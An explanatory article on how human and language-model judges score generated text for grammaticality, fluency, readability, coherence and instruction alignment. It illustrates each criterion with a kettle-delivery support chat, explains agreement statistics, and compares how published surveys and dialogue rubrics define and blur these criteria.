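# Grammar, readability, fluency and coherence as separate criteria of text quality, and whether judges can tell them apart

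## What do grammar, readability, fluency and coherence mean, and what separates surface from discourse?

Evaluating generated text means scoring the quality of what a machine has written, such as a translation, a summary or a customer-support chat. Researchers seldom ask for a single overall score. Instead, they give a judge, either a person or a language model, a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, each with a definition and a scale. Many rubrics include grammar, readability, fluency and coherence, often alongside a score for whether the text followed the prompt. Separate scores help researchers identify what needs fixing. A chatbot that writes clumsy sentences needs a different repair from one that loses track of the customer's request, but both could get the same overall score of 3 out of 5.

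Separate scores help only if judges assign them separately, and testing that requires first settling whether the criteria are different things. *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations for Guiding Evaluation Design* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) derives 114 standard criteria from surveys covering 933 evaluation experiments in natural language processing. The working definitions below mostly follow that paper, though other researchers use the same names for other things.

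### The criteria, and one conversation spoiled five ways

Suppose a developer asks a text generator to write a short chat in which a customer of an online shop changes the delivery address for an order. In a good result, a customer named Marta might write, "I ordered a kettle yesterday, but I gave you my old address." The agent replies, "No problem, Marta. Where should we send it?" Marta answers, "To 12 Mill Lane, please," and the agent finishes with "Done. Your kettle will arrive there on Friday."

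Grammaticality is whether sentences obey the rules of the language, regardless of what they mean. "The kettle will phone your address on Friday" is nonsense but grammatical. If Marta instead writes "I order a kettle yesterday, but I gived you my old adress," the conversation still makes sense and the kettle still gets to Mill Lane, but the verbs are wrong. Strictly, the misspelling is a separate fault, and Belz and colleagues give spelling its own criterion, but here it counts with grammar. Belz and colleagues class grammaticality among the criteria that rest on countable errors, so a text with no errors cannot do better. Fluency and coherence have no such maximum, and a judge who scores them has to weigh several things at once.

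Fluency is whether sentences read smoothly and as a competent speaker would write them. "I performed the order of a kettle on the previous day, but I communicated to you my former address" is grammatical but not fluent, because nobody talks like that. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (Chung and Freienthal, 2026), three native Estonian speakers reported similar problems in machine-written customer-support dialogues they annotated. One agent opened with "Harald siin", a literal translation of "Harald here", where an Estonian would more likely say "Mina olen Harald" ("I am Harald"). The annotators could often detect the English phrasing behind the Estonian, and they compared some of the writing to that of an upper-intermediate learner.

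Good grammar doesn't guarantee fluency, but bad grammar nearly always reduces it. The exceptions are colloquial sentences such as "There's two kettles in the box", which breaks number agreement even though fluent speakers say such things every day. Some of the correlation between grammar and fluency scores therefore comes from the definitions rather than from errors by the judge.

Naturalness is whether a real speaker would produce the wording or the behaviour. In single utterances, it is hard to distinguish from fluency. *GRUEN for Evaluating Linguistic Quality of Generated Text* (Zhu and Bhat, 2020) tests an automatic quality metric on dialogue data in which the naturalness score measures how likely it is that a native speaker produced the utterance. Over a whole conversation, an agent can write fluent sentences without behaving like a real person, for example by beginning every message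 with "Thank you for contacting us, Marta".

Readability is how easily a reader takes in the text. Belz and colleagues tie it to measures such as Flesch Reading Ease, a formula that rewards short words and short sentences. Suppose the agent closes with "As the parcel has yet to leave our depot, we have substituted the address you supplied for the one recorded at the time of purchase, and, barring delay on the carrier's part, delivery will follow on Friday." The sentence is grammatical and fluent, but a tired customer will have to read it twice. Text can also be very easy to read but not at all fluent, as in "I have a kettle. The kettle is new. The address is old. The address is wrong."

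Coherence is whether the parts of a text or conversation fit together into a whole that makes sense. If the agent says the kettle will arrive "there" on Friday and only afterwards asks where to send it, each sentence is fine on its own, but the conversation doesn't make sense. The same is true if the agent signs off with "Done, Peter" to a customer with a different name. The Estonian annotators marked dialogues as incoherent when customers' names or quantities of goods changed partway through, when one customer bought a bicycle and then asked how to pay for it, and when another needed to return an item that had not yet arrived. Belz and colleagues would classify the changed name under a related criterion, internal consistency. Dialogue rubrics rarely include both criteria, and here the changed name counts against coherence.

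Linguists distinguish coherence from cohesion, the visible links in a text: pronouns, connectives such as "because" and "but", and repeated words. A passage can have plenty of these links and still be incoherent: "Marta ordered a kettle. It boils water. Water covers most of the planet, and therefore our office closes at six." A passage can also be coherent with almost none: "Nobody answered the door. The courier left." Readers infer that the courier left because nobody answered. Belz and colleagues call cohesion necessary but not sufficient for coherence. The courier example fits that claim only if words from the same topic count as a link, as they do in their scheme. If cohesion means only pronouns and connectives, it isn't necessary for coherence.

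Links such as pronouns and connectives can even make a text less coherent. Pitler, Louis and Nenkova (2010), in *Automatic Evaluation of Linguistic Quality in Multi-Document Summarization*, studied summarisers that copied whole sentences from news articles. A sentence beginning "But he" made sense in its article, but in the summary it often followed a sentence about somebody else. They cite an earlier manual analysis in which more than 30% of the revisions needed to make automatic summaries coherent dealt with references that readers could not resolve or unclear relations between sentences. Counting pronouns and connectives is therefore a poor way to score coherence in machine-made text. Pitler and colleagues also checked whether the sentence before each link was the same as in the source article.

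Instruction alignment is whether the text did what the prompt or scenario asked for. If the scenario called for a customer who wants to change a shipping address, a chat in which Marta asks about a late refund and the agent looks it up and gives a date would fail this criterion, even if its English were easy, natural and orderly. In the terms of Belz and colleagues, most of the other criteria concern the output in its own right, whereas this one concerns the output relative to its input. To measure it, Chung and Freienthal gave a model judge only the finished dialogue and had it pick the industry, the customer's problem, the channel, the agent's experience and whether the agent was human or a bot. They then compared the picks with the settings behind the dialogue. For Marta's chat, a judge would pick "track refund" where the setting was "change shipping address", and the dialogue would lose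 a point. The method is less reliable when settings overlap. A shop that sells kettles online might belong under kitchen appliances or under e-commerce, so a wrong pick there is weak evidence of a fault in the text.

The table sets out which scores each spoiled version ought to lower.

| Version of the chat | Grammaticality | Fluency | Readability | Coherence | Instruction alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
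| Wrong verbs and spelling | falls | falls | may fall | holds | holds |
| Correct but translated-sounding | holds | falls | may fall | holds | holds |
| Long, hard sentences | holds | holds | falls | holds | holds |
| Turns out of order, or Marta becomes Peter | holds | holds | may fall | falls | holds |
| Sound chat about a refund | holds | holds | holds | holds | falls |

The table has no column for naturalness because the entries would depend on whether a rubric applies it to sentences or to behaviour. The "may fall" cells matter when interpreting experiments. A judge can defensibly lower readability when the turns are scrambled, since the chat is harder to take in, but has no defensible reason to lower coherence because of "gived".

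### How much text must the judge see?

Researchers often sort these criteria into two groups. A judge can mostly score surface-level criteria from single sentences, but needs several sentences or turns, or the instruction as well, to score discourse-level criteria. Chung and Freienthal class grammar, readability and fluency as surface-level, and put coherence and instruction alignment in a second group they call pragmatic.

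The line between surface and discourse is clearer if we imagine printing each sentence of the chat on its own card, shuffling the cards and showing them to a judge one at a time. The judge would still see the wrong verbs, the translated wording and the solicitor's prose on individual cards. But the version with its turns out of order would produce the same cards as the sound original, so no judge could tell the two apart. The judge would find no fault in the refund chat, even with its cards back in order, until they read the instruction.

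Zhu and Bhat's automatic metric has the same structure. Its grammar score is an average over individual sentences, and its redundancy penalty compares every pair of sentences. Its focus score compares neighbouring sentences. Its coherence score splits the text in two at each possible point and uses a model to distinguish the original order of the two pieces from the swapped order. Shuffling the sentences would change the focus and coherence scores but not the grammar and redundancy scores. Redundancy therefore does not fit neatly into either the surface or the discourse group, because a judge needs more than one sentence to detect it but does not need to know their order.

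Several common faults are awkward in the same way, such as pronouns that refer to nothing. "Your kettle will arrive there on Friday" is a good sentence, but if Marta never gave a new address, "there" has no meaning. The Document Understanding Conference, a series of summarisation contests in the 2000s, had a criterion for this, referential clarity, which it scored separately from grammaticality and coherence.

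Even grammar can depend on another sentence. *On Context Span Needed for Machine Translation Evaluation* (Castilho, Popović and Way, 2020) gives the example of a reviewer who writes "So I ordered a replacement." In Serbian, the verb ending depends on whether the writer is a man or a woman. If the same reviewer used the feminine ending in one message and the masculine in the next, each message would be grammatical on its own but not together. *Identifying Context-Dependent Translations for Evaluation Set Production* (Wicks and Post, 2023) presents a tool that finds such sentences for testing translation systems. It looks for pronouns whose gender, formality or animacy depends on context, omitted verb phrases ("Yes, she did") and ambiguous noun endings.

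Castilho and colleagues also tried to measure how common the problem is. They showed speakers of 18 languages English sentences from reviews, subtitles and *Alice in Wonderland*, and asked whether they could confidently translate each one on its own. For 107 of 300 sentences, more than 40% of respondents said no. They retested 95 of those with the two preceding sentences attached, and 22 still failed by the same standard. In a closer look at Serbian and Portuguese, some sentences needed up to ten preceding sentences, and others up to ten following ones. Sentences that look complete often depend on the text around them, though these figures overstate the difficulty for a judge who only scores English. A translator has to choose a gender that English leaves open, and some respondents said no because of typing errors or words they did not know.

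Repetition is also hard to classify as surface or discourse. If the agent asks "Where should we send it?" and asks again after Marta has answered, each question is fine on its own, but having both is a fault. Pitler and colleagues point out that some repetition helps a text hold together, and only too much makes it redundant. The summarisation contests treated repeating a name such as "Bill Clinton" where "he" would do as a flaw. This seems like a surface matter because it concerns wording, but a judge can spot the flaw only by taking the earlier mention into account.

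Register, the level of formality, can shift within a conversation. If an agent starts with "Good afternoon, Ms Lind" and ends with "Yep, all sorted, mate", both sentences are natural, but the change between them is jarring. Register can also be wrong throughout. The Estonian annotators found many dialogues too formal for customer support, and objected to "kuid" and "ning", words for "but" and "and" that are more literary than spoken. A judge can notice this without seeing an earlier turn, as long as they know it is a support conversation. The surface/discourse split therefore works best as a description of the least text a judge needs to notice the typical fault, and it can fail for individual faults.

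How much of a text judges see changes their scores, and not only on discourse-level criteria. In *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020), professionals chose between a human and a machine translation of Chinese news, sometimes sentence by sentence and sometimes as whole articles. One group judged adequacy, or whether the translation keeps the meaning of the source. With isolated sentences, they chose the machine 49.5% of the time and the human 41.4%, a difference that was not significant. With whole articles, the machine's share dropped to 37.0% and the human's rose to 52.0%. Context had a less decisive effect on fluency, which another group judged. They preferred the human translation either way, and seeing whole articles reduced their choices for the machine from 31.7% to 22.0%. The human share stayed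 at about half, so the choices the machine lost became ties. Part of both shifts may come from pooling many sentences into one choice rather than from links between sentences.

*Context Does Matter* (2024) reports that annotators who saw a chatbot's reply without the earlier turns were more inclined to call it relevant, since they had no evidence that it wasn't. *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, a study of translation scoring, found that damage to the surrounding text can also change the scores that annotators give to an individual sentence.

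### How judges give scores, and how researchers compare them

Most judges score on a rating scale. The summarisation contests used 1 to 5 for every criterion. Chung and Freienthal had their human judges answer yes or no for coherence and choose from 0 to 3 for fluency. In machine translation, raters commonly give a score from 0 to 100, and the organisers then standardise each rater's scores so that harsh and lenient raters can be compared. Judges can instead rank texts, picking only the best of two or more. They agree more when they rank, as Läubli and colleagues note, but a ranking does not show how much better the winner is. A model judge receives the same rubric and text as a person, in a prompt, and returns a number for each criterion. Both kinds of judge usually give several scores in one sitting, so their impression of one criterion can influence their scores on the others, which psychologists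 call the halo effect.

Correlation describes whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. It runs from 1 (perfectly together) through 0 (no such pattern) to −1 (one rises as the other falls). Pearson's version measures how close the points lie to a straight line, and Spearman's does the same with ranks in place of scores. Correlation ignores level, so two judges' scores correlate perfectly even if one judge is always exactly one point harsher. It also requires variation. If every chat gets 3 out of 3 for coherence, the correlation between coherence and grammar scores is undefined.

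Kendall's tau compares two rankings by counting pairs. Suppose four chatbots are ranked A, B, C, D on fluency and A, C, D, B on coherence. Four items make six pairs. A ranks above B, C and D in both rankings, and C ranks above D in both, so four pairs agree. B ranks above C and D on fluency but below them on coherence, so two pairs are swapped. Tau is the number of agreeing pairs minus the number of swapped pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, which here is (4 − 2) / 6, or 0.33. Identical rankings give 1 and a complete reversal gives −1. Tied items need an adjusted formula. Tau is coarse when there are few items. Chung and Freienthal ranked six text generators, which makes 15 pairs, so each swapped pair lowers tau by 2/15, or about 0.13. Two near-ties falling the other way can change it by about 0.27.

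Correlation and tau can compare two criteria or two judges. Whether judges give the same text the same score is a different matter, and raw percentages mislead here, because judges who say "coherent" to almost everything will agree often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected by chance, and divides by the most that the judges could have gained over chance:

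κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

If two judges each call 90 of 100 chats coherent, chance alone would have them agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 for a shared yes, plus 0.1 × 0.1 for a shared no). If they give the same verdict on 84, kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11. If each judge instead calls 50 of another 100 chats coherent, and they again agree on 84, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.68. The judges agree equally often in both cases, but kappa is higher in the second because the chats are more mixed.

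The Estonian annotators reached a kappa of 0.385 for coherence and 0.321 for fluency, both "fair" by the usual guidelines. But about 84% of the dialogues were ultimately labelled "coherent". If each annotator said yes at about that rate, a kappa of 0.385 would mean that their verdicts matched on roughly 84% of dialogues, which is much closer agreement than "fair" suggests.

Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, but it is calculated from disagreement. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of judges, even if some of them skipped some texts. It can also count a 4 against a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5, whereas plain kappa treats the two as equal. Like kappa, it is sensitive to lopsided scores, so a low alpha on a set of uniformly good texts may be due more to the texts' similar quality than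 to the judges.

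## Do evaluations that use the same name measure the same thing?

Kappa and correlation are useful for comparing judges only when the judges score the same thing, and a shared name does not guarantee that they do. Two papers may both report fluency out of 5 even though one team asked whether the sentences were grammatical and the other asked whether they were pleasant to read.

The practice of giving generated text several scores comes largely from machine translation. In the early 1990s, the US defence research agency DARPA organised evaluations in which judges scored translations for fluency and adequacy. They could score fluency from the English alone, but for adequacy they had to compare the text with a professional translation of the same passage. Researchers have since defined adequacy in different ways. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues,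 2024) draws on about 300 papers to define the most common criteria. It quotes one published definition of adequacy as the amount of information preserved, under which padding does not lower the score. Its own definition also requires the text to leave out unnecessary points.

### The five questions of the summarisation contests

By the mid-2000s, the Document Understanding Conference (DUC) had split the quality of the writing into five scores. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran these contests, and its assessors checked each summary against five statements, which Dang sets out in *Overview of DUC 2006*:

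- Grammaticality: the summary has no datelines, stray formatting, capitalisation errors or ungrammatical sentences that make it hard to read.
- Non-redundancy: it does not needlessly repeat sentences, facts or full names.
- Referential clarity: readers can tell who or what each pronoun and noun phrase refers to, and what part that person or thing plays in the story.
- Focus: every sentence relates to the rest of the summary.
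- Structure and coherence: the summary builds from sentence to sentence and is more than "a heap of related information".

None of the five is called fluency. The grammaticality question also covers layout, and it mentions ease of reading, which other rubrics score separately.

In 2006, 34 research teams entered systems that had to answer each of 50 complex questions in at most 250 words, using 25 news articles per question. One assessor scored all the summaries for a given question, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good). Assessors gave the five language scores first, then a score for how much relevant information the summary contained. At the end, they gave an overall "gut" reaction, and many found it helpful to ask themselves how much they would pay for the summary.

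The organisers also entered a baseline that copied the opening of the most recent article. It averaged 4.22 for structure and coherence, almost a point above the best research system, because a journalist had written its text as one piece. It averaged 2.04 for relevant information, second from the bottom, a difference that a single overall score would have hidden.

### One name, many meanings

The DUC assessors shared a set of written questions, but research teams elsewhere mostly wrote their own. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) searched 578 papers from the main conferences on language generation between 2000 and 2019, and found 165 with human evaluations. These papers contained 478 evaluations of single criteria, under 204 names. In 279 of the 478 cases the paper did not define the criterion, and in 311 it did not print the question put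 to the judges. Howcroft and colleagues used whatever information they could find to work out what the judges had assessed, then grouped the evaluations that seemed to match, which left 71 distinct criteria.

The surveyors also found single names with several meanings (15 for fluency, 10 for readability and 8 for coherence), so a glossary of synonyms would not fix the problem. Some authors used "fluency" for grammaticality, some for readability, some for how human the text seemed, and others for a mixture. In one of its eight meanings, "coherence" stood for fluency plus grammaticality, which has little to do with whether a text makes sense as a whole. Fluency was among the most common names, but when the surveyors counted by meaning, it came joint seventh, with 17 evaluations compared with 39 for grammaticality.

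The survey's exact numbers are uncertain. When nine annotators independently labelled which criterion each evaluation measured in the same set of papers, their agreement had an alpha of only 0.12, and the five who agreed most reached 0.25. The team then revised its guidelines but did not report another agreement test. The published list of 15 meanings of fluency also includes one combination twice. Still, the low agreement supports the survey's main claim, because annotators disagreed partly because the papers did not make clear what the judges had scored.

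Chatbot research has the same problem. Liang and Li (2021), in *Towards Standard Criteria for human evaluation of Chatbots*, reviewed 105 papers from 2016 to 2020. By their reading, nearly half of the uses of "fluency" meant grammaticality or naturalness, and half of the uses of "coherence" meant relevance, consistency or keeping track of the context.

A much larger survey cannot show whether matters have improved, because it sorted the names of criteria without looking at their definitions. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract criteria from papers published between 2020 and 2025. They collected 7,418 names, counting "fluency" and "Fluency" as two. After they merged the variants, fluency was the most common criterion in human evaluations, with 806 papers. That total includes any paper that used "fluency" to mean grammaticality.

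### A taxonomy of 114 criteria

Belz and colleagues offer their 114 standard criteria, called QCET (Quality Criteria for Evaluation Taxonomy), as a remedy. The scheme draws on 933 evaluations, 478 from the survey by Howcroft and colleagues and 455 from two new surveys covering 120 papers in total. The new surveys added only 19 criteria, which Belz and colleagues take as a sign that the list is reasonably complete.

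They decide whether two evaluations measure the same criterion by asking what makes a system better in each. In one of their examples, eight people booked flights through a dialogue system. In another, 200 people tried two search engines. The users and tasks were different, but both times the better system was the one that let people finish sooner, so both evaluations measured task completion speed.

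Three decisions then determine where a criterion belongs:

- What does the judge compare the output with? It can be nothing at all, the input, a target output such as a reference translation, or something outside the system, such as a style guide or the needs of its users.
- Is the criterion a matter of correctness, goodness or a feature? Correctness depends on countable errors. Goodness has a preferred end of the scale but no such error count. With a feature, such as formality, either end can be better, depending on the purpose.
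- Does the criterion concern form, content, or the output as a whole? "As a whole" means that the judge does not separate form from content. It has nothing to do with the length of the text.

The paper's appendix gives each criterion a code based on these decisions. Grammaticality, for example, is QOC-f-1, which stands for quality of the output in its own right, correctness, form, and first item.

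| Criterion | Code | Compared with | Type | Part of the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammaticality | QOC-f-1 | nothing | correctness | form |
| Readability | QOG-w-2 | nothing | goodness | whole |
| Fluency | QOG-w-3 | nothing | goodness | whole |
| Coherence | QOG-c-3 | nothing | goodness | content |
| Naturalness | QEG-f-1, QEG-c-1, QEG-w-1 | context or group of speakers | goodness | form, content or whole |
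| Instruction alignment | no single code | input | varies | varies |

Some of these placements are less settled than the codes suggest. The main text uses coherence as its example of a property of the whole output, because poor form as well as poor content can detract from it. But a few lines later it lists coherence under content, as the appendix does. A note in the appendix restricts grammaticality to the judgement of native speakers. On a literal reading of that note, a language model that grades grammar is measuring something else, perhaps the separate criterion of adherence to syntactic rules.

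In QCET, naturalness means how likely someone would be to say the text in a given situation. The naturalness scores that Zhu and Bhat used would come under QCET's "native speaker likeness" instead.

Instruction alignment has no entry of its own. Yang and colleagues assigned the name "instruction-following" to consistency with input, a correctness criterion about content. Chung and Freienthal have a model guess the settings behind a dialogue, and the closest match for that method is "control over multiple attributes", a feature of the whole output. A third candidate, relevance to input, is a goodness criterion. The three are alike only in that the judge needs the input.

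Fluency and readability have the opposite problem. They are classified the same way on all three of the taxonomy's decisions, so only their definitions distinguish them. None of the decisions concerns how much text a judge has to see, so the taxonomy cannot be used to determine which criteria are surface-level.

### Three definitions of fluency and one question about a kettle

Belz and colleagues begin their paper with three descriptions of fluency, all from 2020. Yu and colleagues, who generated questions, described the task only as "judging the question fluency". Van de Cruys, who generated poems, wanted text that was "grammatical and syntactically well-formed". Pan and colleagues, who also generated questions, wanted each question to be grammatical and accord "with the correct logic".

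Suppose a shop's chatbot asks a customer, "After the kettle reaches you, which address should we send it to?" The table compares that question with two rewrites, on the assumption that judges who are given no definition of "fluent" use its everyday sense.

| Version | Yu: no definition | Van de Cruys: grammar | Pan: grammar and logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| "After the kettle reaches you, which address should we send it to?" | high | high | low |
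| "Before the kettle departs, to which address do you wish that we perform its sending?" | low | high | high |
| "Before the kettle leave, which address should we sends it to?" | low | low | low |

If the chatbot's developers updated it from the first version to the second, they could report that fluency had fallen, stayed the same or risen, depending on whose definition they used.

The "low" for the first version under Pan's definition is uncertain. Because the version has perfect grammar but flawed logic, one judge might give it 3 out of 5 and another 1. Howcroft and colleagues found 50 evaluations that asked judges about two or more criteria in one question. They cite evidence that answers to such questions vary more, because people weigh the criteria differently.

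Other published definitions are circular. Among those Hu and colleagues collected, one describes grammar as the ability to write "grammatically correct and fluent" text. Another describes fluent sentences as "grammatically correct, easy to read and understand". A third defines readability as how fluent the language is, judged by its error rate. A judge who gave similar scores on all three criteria would only be following these definitions.

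Even careful definitions of fluency conflict. Hu and colleagues apply the term to individual sentences, and in their detailed definition they tell judges to consider complex syntax and repetition. Belz and colleagues say that fluent language need not be simple, and they score redundancy separately. A long but well-made sentence could therefore lose points for fluency under the first definition but not the second.

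### Where does readability belong?

Researchers disagree about what readability means and whether it is one criterion among several or a heading for a group of them. DUC used it as the heading for all five language questions, including the one on coherence. Hu and colleagues arrange 11 criteria in a tree, with overall quality at the top. Overall quality divides into readability, which covers the writing itself, and adequacy, which covers how well the text matches its source. Readability divides into fluency, coherence and simplicity, and grammaticality comes under fluency.

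Other schemes treat readability much more narrowly. Chung and Freienthal place it in their surface-level group. Liang and Li group it with grammar under writing quality, and mention one chatbot paper that defines it simply as grammaticality.

Belz and Mille worked on both the 2020 survey and QCET, but the two define readability differently. In the survey, a text was readable if readers could get through it without having to look back. QCET instead ties readability to short words and sentences, and uses fluency for the quality that lets a reader absorb the text without being brought "up short". Fluency in QCET is therefore close to readability in the survey.

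The choice of definition affects how researchers interpret experiments. The formula for Flesch Reading Ease is:

score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Higher Flesch scores mean easier text. The formula doesn't use sentence order, so shuffling a conversation leaves the score the same. In Hu and colleagues' tree, shuffling damages coherence and so should lower readability too. If a judge gave a shuffled chat a lower readability score, researchers using the tree would count that as correct, but researchers who defined readability by the Flesch formula would say the judge had confused two criteria. Under the tree, readability and fluency scores should also show some correlation, since one criterion includes the other.

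### Standard names or definitions for each task?

The main argument for standard names is that results from different studies can't be combined without them. Yang and colleagues found that the correlation between model and human judges on fluency varied widely across studies. Some of that variation may come from differences in the judges or texts, and some from differences in what researchers called fluency. Belz and colleagues add that, with standard names, regulators who enforce the EU's AI Act could specify which criteria developers must test and check whether they had done so.

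Model judges may also rely more on a criterion's name than people do. When Hu and colleagues replaced detailed definitions of the criteria with just their names, GPT-3.5's scores changed little, whereas human judges did respond to the wording. If that holds for newer models, a researcher who gives a familiar name an unusual meaning may get scores for the usual meaning.

But what counts as good writing depends on the task. The literary words that the Estonian annotators disliked in customer support would suit a novel, so general definitions have to leave the standard open. QCET defines relevance as being relevant "in a given sense", which each evaluation must specify, and its one-line definition of fluency is that a better system produces more fluent outputs. A fixed list of criteria also goes out of date. Yang and colleagues had to add six criteria to an earlier version of QCET, including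 empathy, creativity and whether a system refuses requests appropriately.

These arguments are compatible, because a standard name helps readers compare studies while a task-specific definition tells judges what to look for. Neither is much use if authors leave out the details, as most authors in the 2020 survey did. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) provides a form for reporting experiments. For each criterion, authors record its type, the part of the output it concerns and what the judge compares the output with. QCET uses the same three decisions, and authors can make them while keeping their own definitions. They still need those definitions, because fluency and readability would get identical answers on the form.

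Howcroft and colleagues also recommend printing the exact question the judges saw. When the name, definition and question disagree, Belz and colleagues go by the question, which makes sense because it is what the judges answered. By that rule, a question worded like Pan and colleagues' definition of fluency would count as measuring two criteria, grammaticality and semantic correctness. If judges scored these separately, readers could compare the grammar score with Van de Cruys's "fluency".

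## How do rubrics for generated dialogue divide the criteria?

Researchers wrote most of the definitions above for single texts, such as summaries or poems. A conversation also has turns, at least two speakers and usually a scenario to follow, and whoever writes a rubric for dialogue must decide how to handle each of these.

### What a conversation adds

A judge can score each message in a conversation or give the whole conversation one score, and the results can differ. Suppose an agent sends ten messages, and nine score 95 out of 100 for coherence. The tenth asks for an address the customer has just given, and scores 20. The average is 87.5, which looks excellent, but a judge scoring the whole conversation may mark it down heavily because the customer has to start again. Scoring each message shows where the fault is, but it may take a score for the whole conversation to reflect how much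 the fault mattered.

*Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems via Large Language Models* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2025) scores coherence by counting faults in conversations with chatbots that recommend films and other items. The judge starts with 4 points and takes off one for each reply that doesn't match what the user wanted, so long conversations have more chances to lose points than short ones. The rubric has no score for a conversation with exactly four mismatched replies, since three leave 1 point and "more than 4" leave none.

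In generated data, a language model often writes both speakers' lines. In *clem*, Chalamalasetti, Hakimov and Schlangen (2025) tested booking assistants by having a second model play the customer, a role known as a user simulator. Their judge scores the two speakers separately for naturalness and coherence, so a confused customer doesn't lower the assistant's scores.

Other rubrics divide the criteria between the speakers less explicitly. In *ToolWeave*, Khandelwal, Punnavajhala and colleagues (2026) generated conversations in which an assistant uses software tools, such as a support-ticket system. In their rubric, naturalness concerns the user's behavior and helpfulness concerns the assistant's answers. If a conversation scores high on one and low on the other, the gap may be due to the difference between the speakers as much as the difference between the criteria.

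In 2020, Mehri and Eskenazi published two dialogue rubrics alongside the automatic metrics USR and FED. For USR, people scored one reply at a time on criteria that included whether it sounded natural and whether it kept to the context. For FED, they applied eight criteria to single replies and ten to whole conversations, with fluency on the first list and coherence on the second. This resembles the split between surface and discourse, but the first list also included relevance, which people can judge only if they read the earlier turns as well as the reply they are scoring.

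### Six rubrics side by side

Two rubrics in the table below come from projects with different aims. In *BaatCheet*, Dasari, Bodana and colleagues (2026) built a collection of informal conversations translated between English and Indian languages. In *Model vs. User*, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues (2026) studied ways of steering a model towards values such as security or independence, through instructions or changes to its internal activations. They scored coherence to check whether steering made the writing worse.

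The table covers only the criteria closest to the ones discussed here, so it omits criteria such as the novelty of a recommended film. Only Chung and Freienthal use the labels "surface" and "pragmatic". The other entries in the last column follow from the definitions.

| Rubric | Criteria and definitions | Scale | Unit judged | Surface or discourse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chung and Freienthal | Grammar, readability, fluency; coherence; instruction alignment (a model guesses the settings from the chat) | For human judges, fluency 0–3 and coherence yes/no | Whole conversation | First three surface, last two discourse |
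| Chen and colleagues | Grammaticality: standard rules. Naturalness: native-like vocabulary and grammar. Coherence: replies match the user's intention | 0–4 | The system's replies, taken together | Surface; surface; discourse |
| Chalamalasetti and colleagues | Naturalness: resemblance to a human speaker. Coherence: fit with earlier turns and progress towards the goal. Task completion: every part of the goal met | 1–5; 1–3; yes/no | Whole conversation, with separate naturalness and coherence scores for each speaker | Mixed; discourse; discourse |
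| Khandelwal and colleagues | Naturalness: realistic user behaviour and flow. Coherence: logical links between turns, and tools used in the right order. Helpfulness: answers meet the user's needs | 1–5 | Whole conversation | All discourse |
| Dasari and colleagues | Naturalness: correct grammar and natural wording. Informality: how casual the language is. Cohesion and coherence: one joint scale | 0–100 | Whole translated conversation, plus a separate accuracy score for each utterance | Mostly surface; mostly surface; discourse |
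| Liscio and colleagues | Coherence: grammar, vocabulary, fluency and logical flow | 0–100 | Each assistant turn, read with the earlier turns | Both in one score |

### Scales that join what the headings separate

The coherence score in the last row is defined as if several kinds of quality rise and fall together. Liscio and colleagues place replies with "significant coherence issues" and multiple grammar errors between 25 and 44, and replies with logical flow and excellent grammar between 85 and 100. A self-contradictory reply in flawless English fits neither description, and neither does a clear argument in broken English, so the judge has to decide which half of the description to ignore.

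They also instruct the judge to score only form and not to penalise wrong or unhelpful answers. But their lowest band includes completely off-topic text, which a judge can recognise only from its content. The paper's main text describes the same score as a measure of fluency and relevance.

A single score may still be enough here, since its purpose was to detect when steering broke the model. With one method, stronger steering cut a small Llama model's average score from 90.3 to 11.6, a drop so large that the failure is clear without separate scores. But if the score had dropped only from 90 to 75, it would not have shown whether the model's grammar had worsened or its replies had become less coherent.

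Dasari and colleagues use a naturalness scale that also covers grammar and gives it priority. Ungrammatical but fairly natural text gets 16 to 30, text with minor errors gets 31 to 45, and grammatical but unnatural text gets 46 to 60. "Kettle's come but it don't work" would therefore score lower than "The kettle has accomplished its arrival but is not in a condition of functioning". This is an odd result for a project about informal conversation, and a judge could avoid it only by treating colloquial grammar as correct.

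Their joint scale for cohesion and coherence has a band for text that is coherent but not cohesive, but none for the reverse, such as the earlier passage that runs from a kettle to office hours. Two of its bands, 31 to 45 and 61 to 75, have the same label, "somewhat" coherent and cohesive, so judges can tell them apart only by their numbers.

A rubric can also combine two criteria through a single word. SynthDST, a 2024 method for generating task-oriented conversations, includes a grammar scale with "incoherent" at its low end, so a judge following the rubric could give a grammatical but incoherent conversation the lowest score for grammar.

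Examples can undermine a sensible definition in the same way. Khandelwal and colleagues define coherence as the flow and logical connection between turns, then give the judge examples of poor coherence and instructions to score such conversations 1 or 2 out of 5. One example is a perfectly coherent exchange in which a user asks for the capital of France, learns that it is Paris, asks for the capital of Germany and learns that it is Berlin. In another, the assistant's fault is that it announces a tool call without writing the call in the required format. A judge who learns from these examples may lower coherence scores for dull or badly formatted conversations.

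### Is naturalness about words or behaviour?

These rubrics are least consistent in where they place naturalness. Chen and colleagues group it with grammar under "language expression". Their judge should mark down "I wish to effect an alteration of my delivery location" regardless of the preceding dialogue, because a native speaker would hardly ever write that.

Using a prompt adopted from earlier work, Khandelwal and colleagues ask the judge to focus on conversational flow and "less on the choice of words". They point out that real users rarely ask similar questions one after another. For example, a customer might ask, "Can you change my address?" The agent replies, "Of course, what's the new one?" and the customer asks, "Could you update my address?" Every sentence is ordinary English, but a real customer would have given the new address.

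Naturalness is a surface-level criterion under the first definition and a discourse-level one under the second. Readers can easily miss which definition a paper uses. The conversations from *ToolWeave* averaged 4.38 out of 5 for naturalness, which the paper's appendix summarises as fluency and human-likeness. Anyone who read that summary but not the prompt would take 4.38 as partly a score for fluent sentences.

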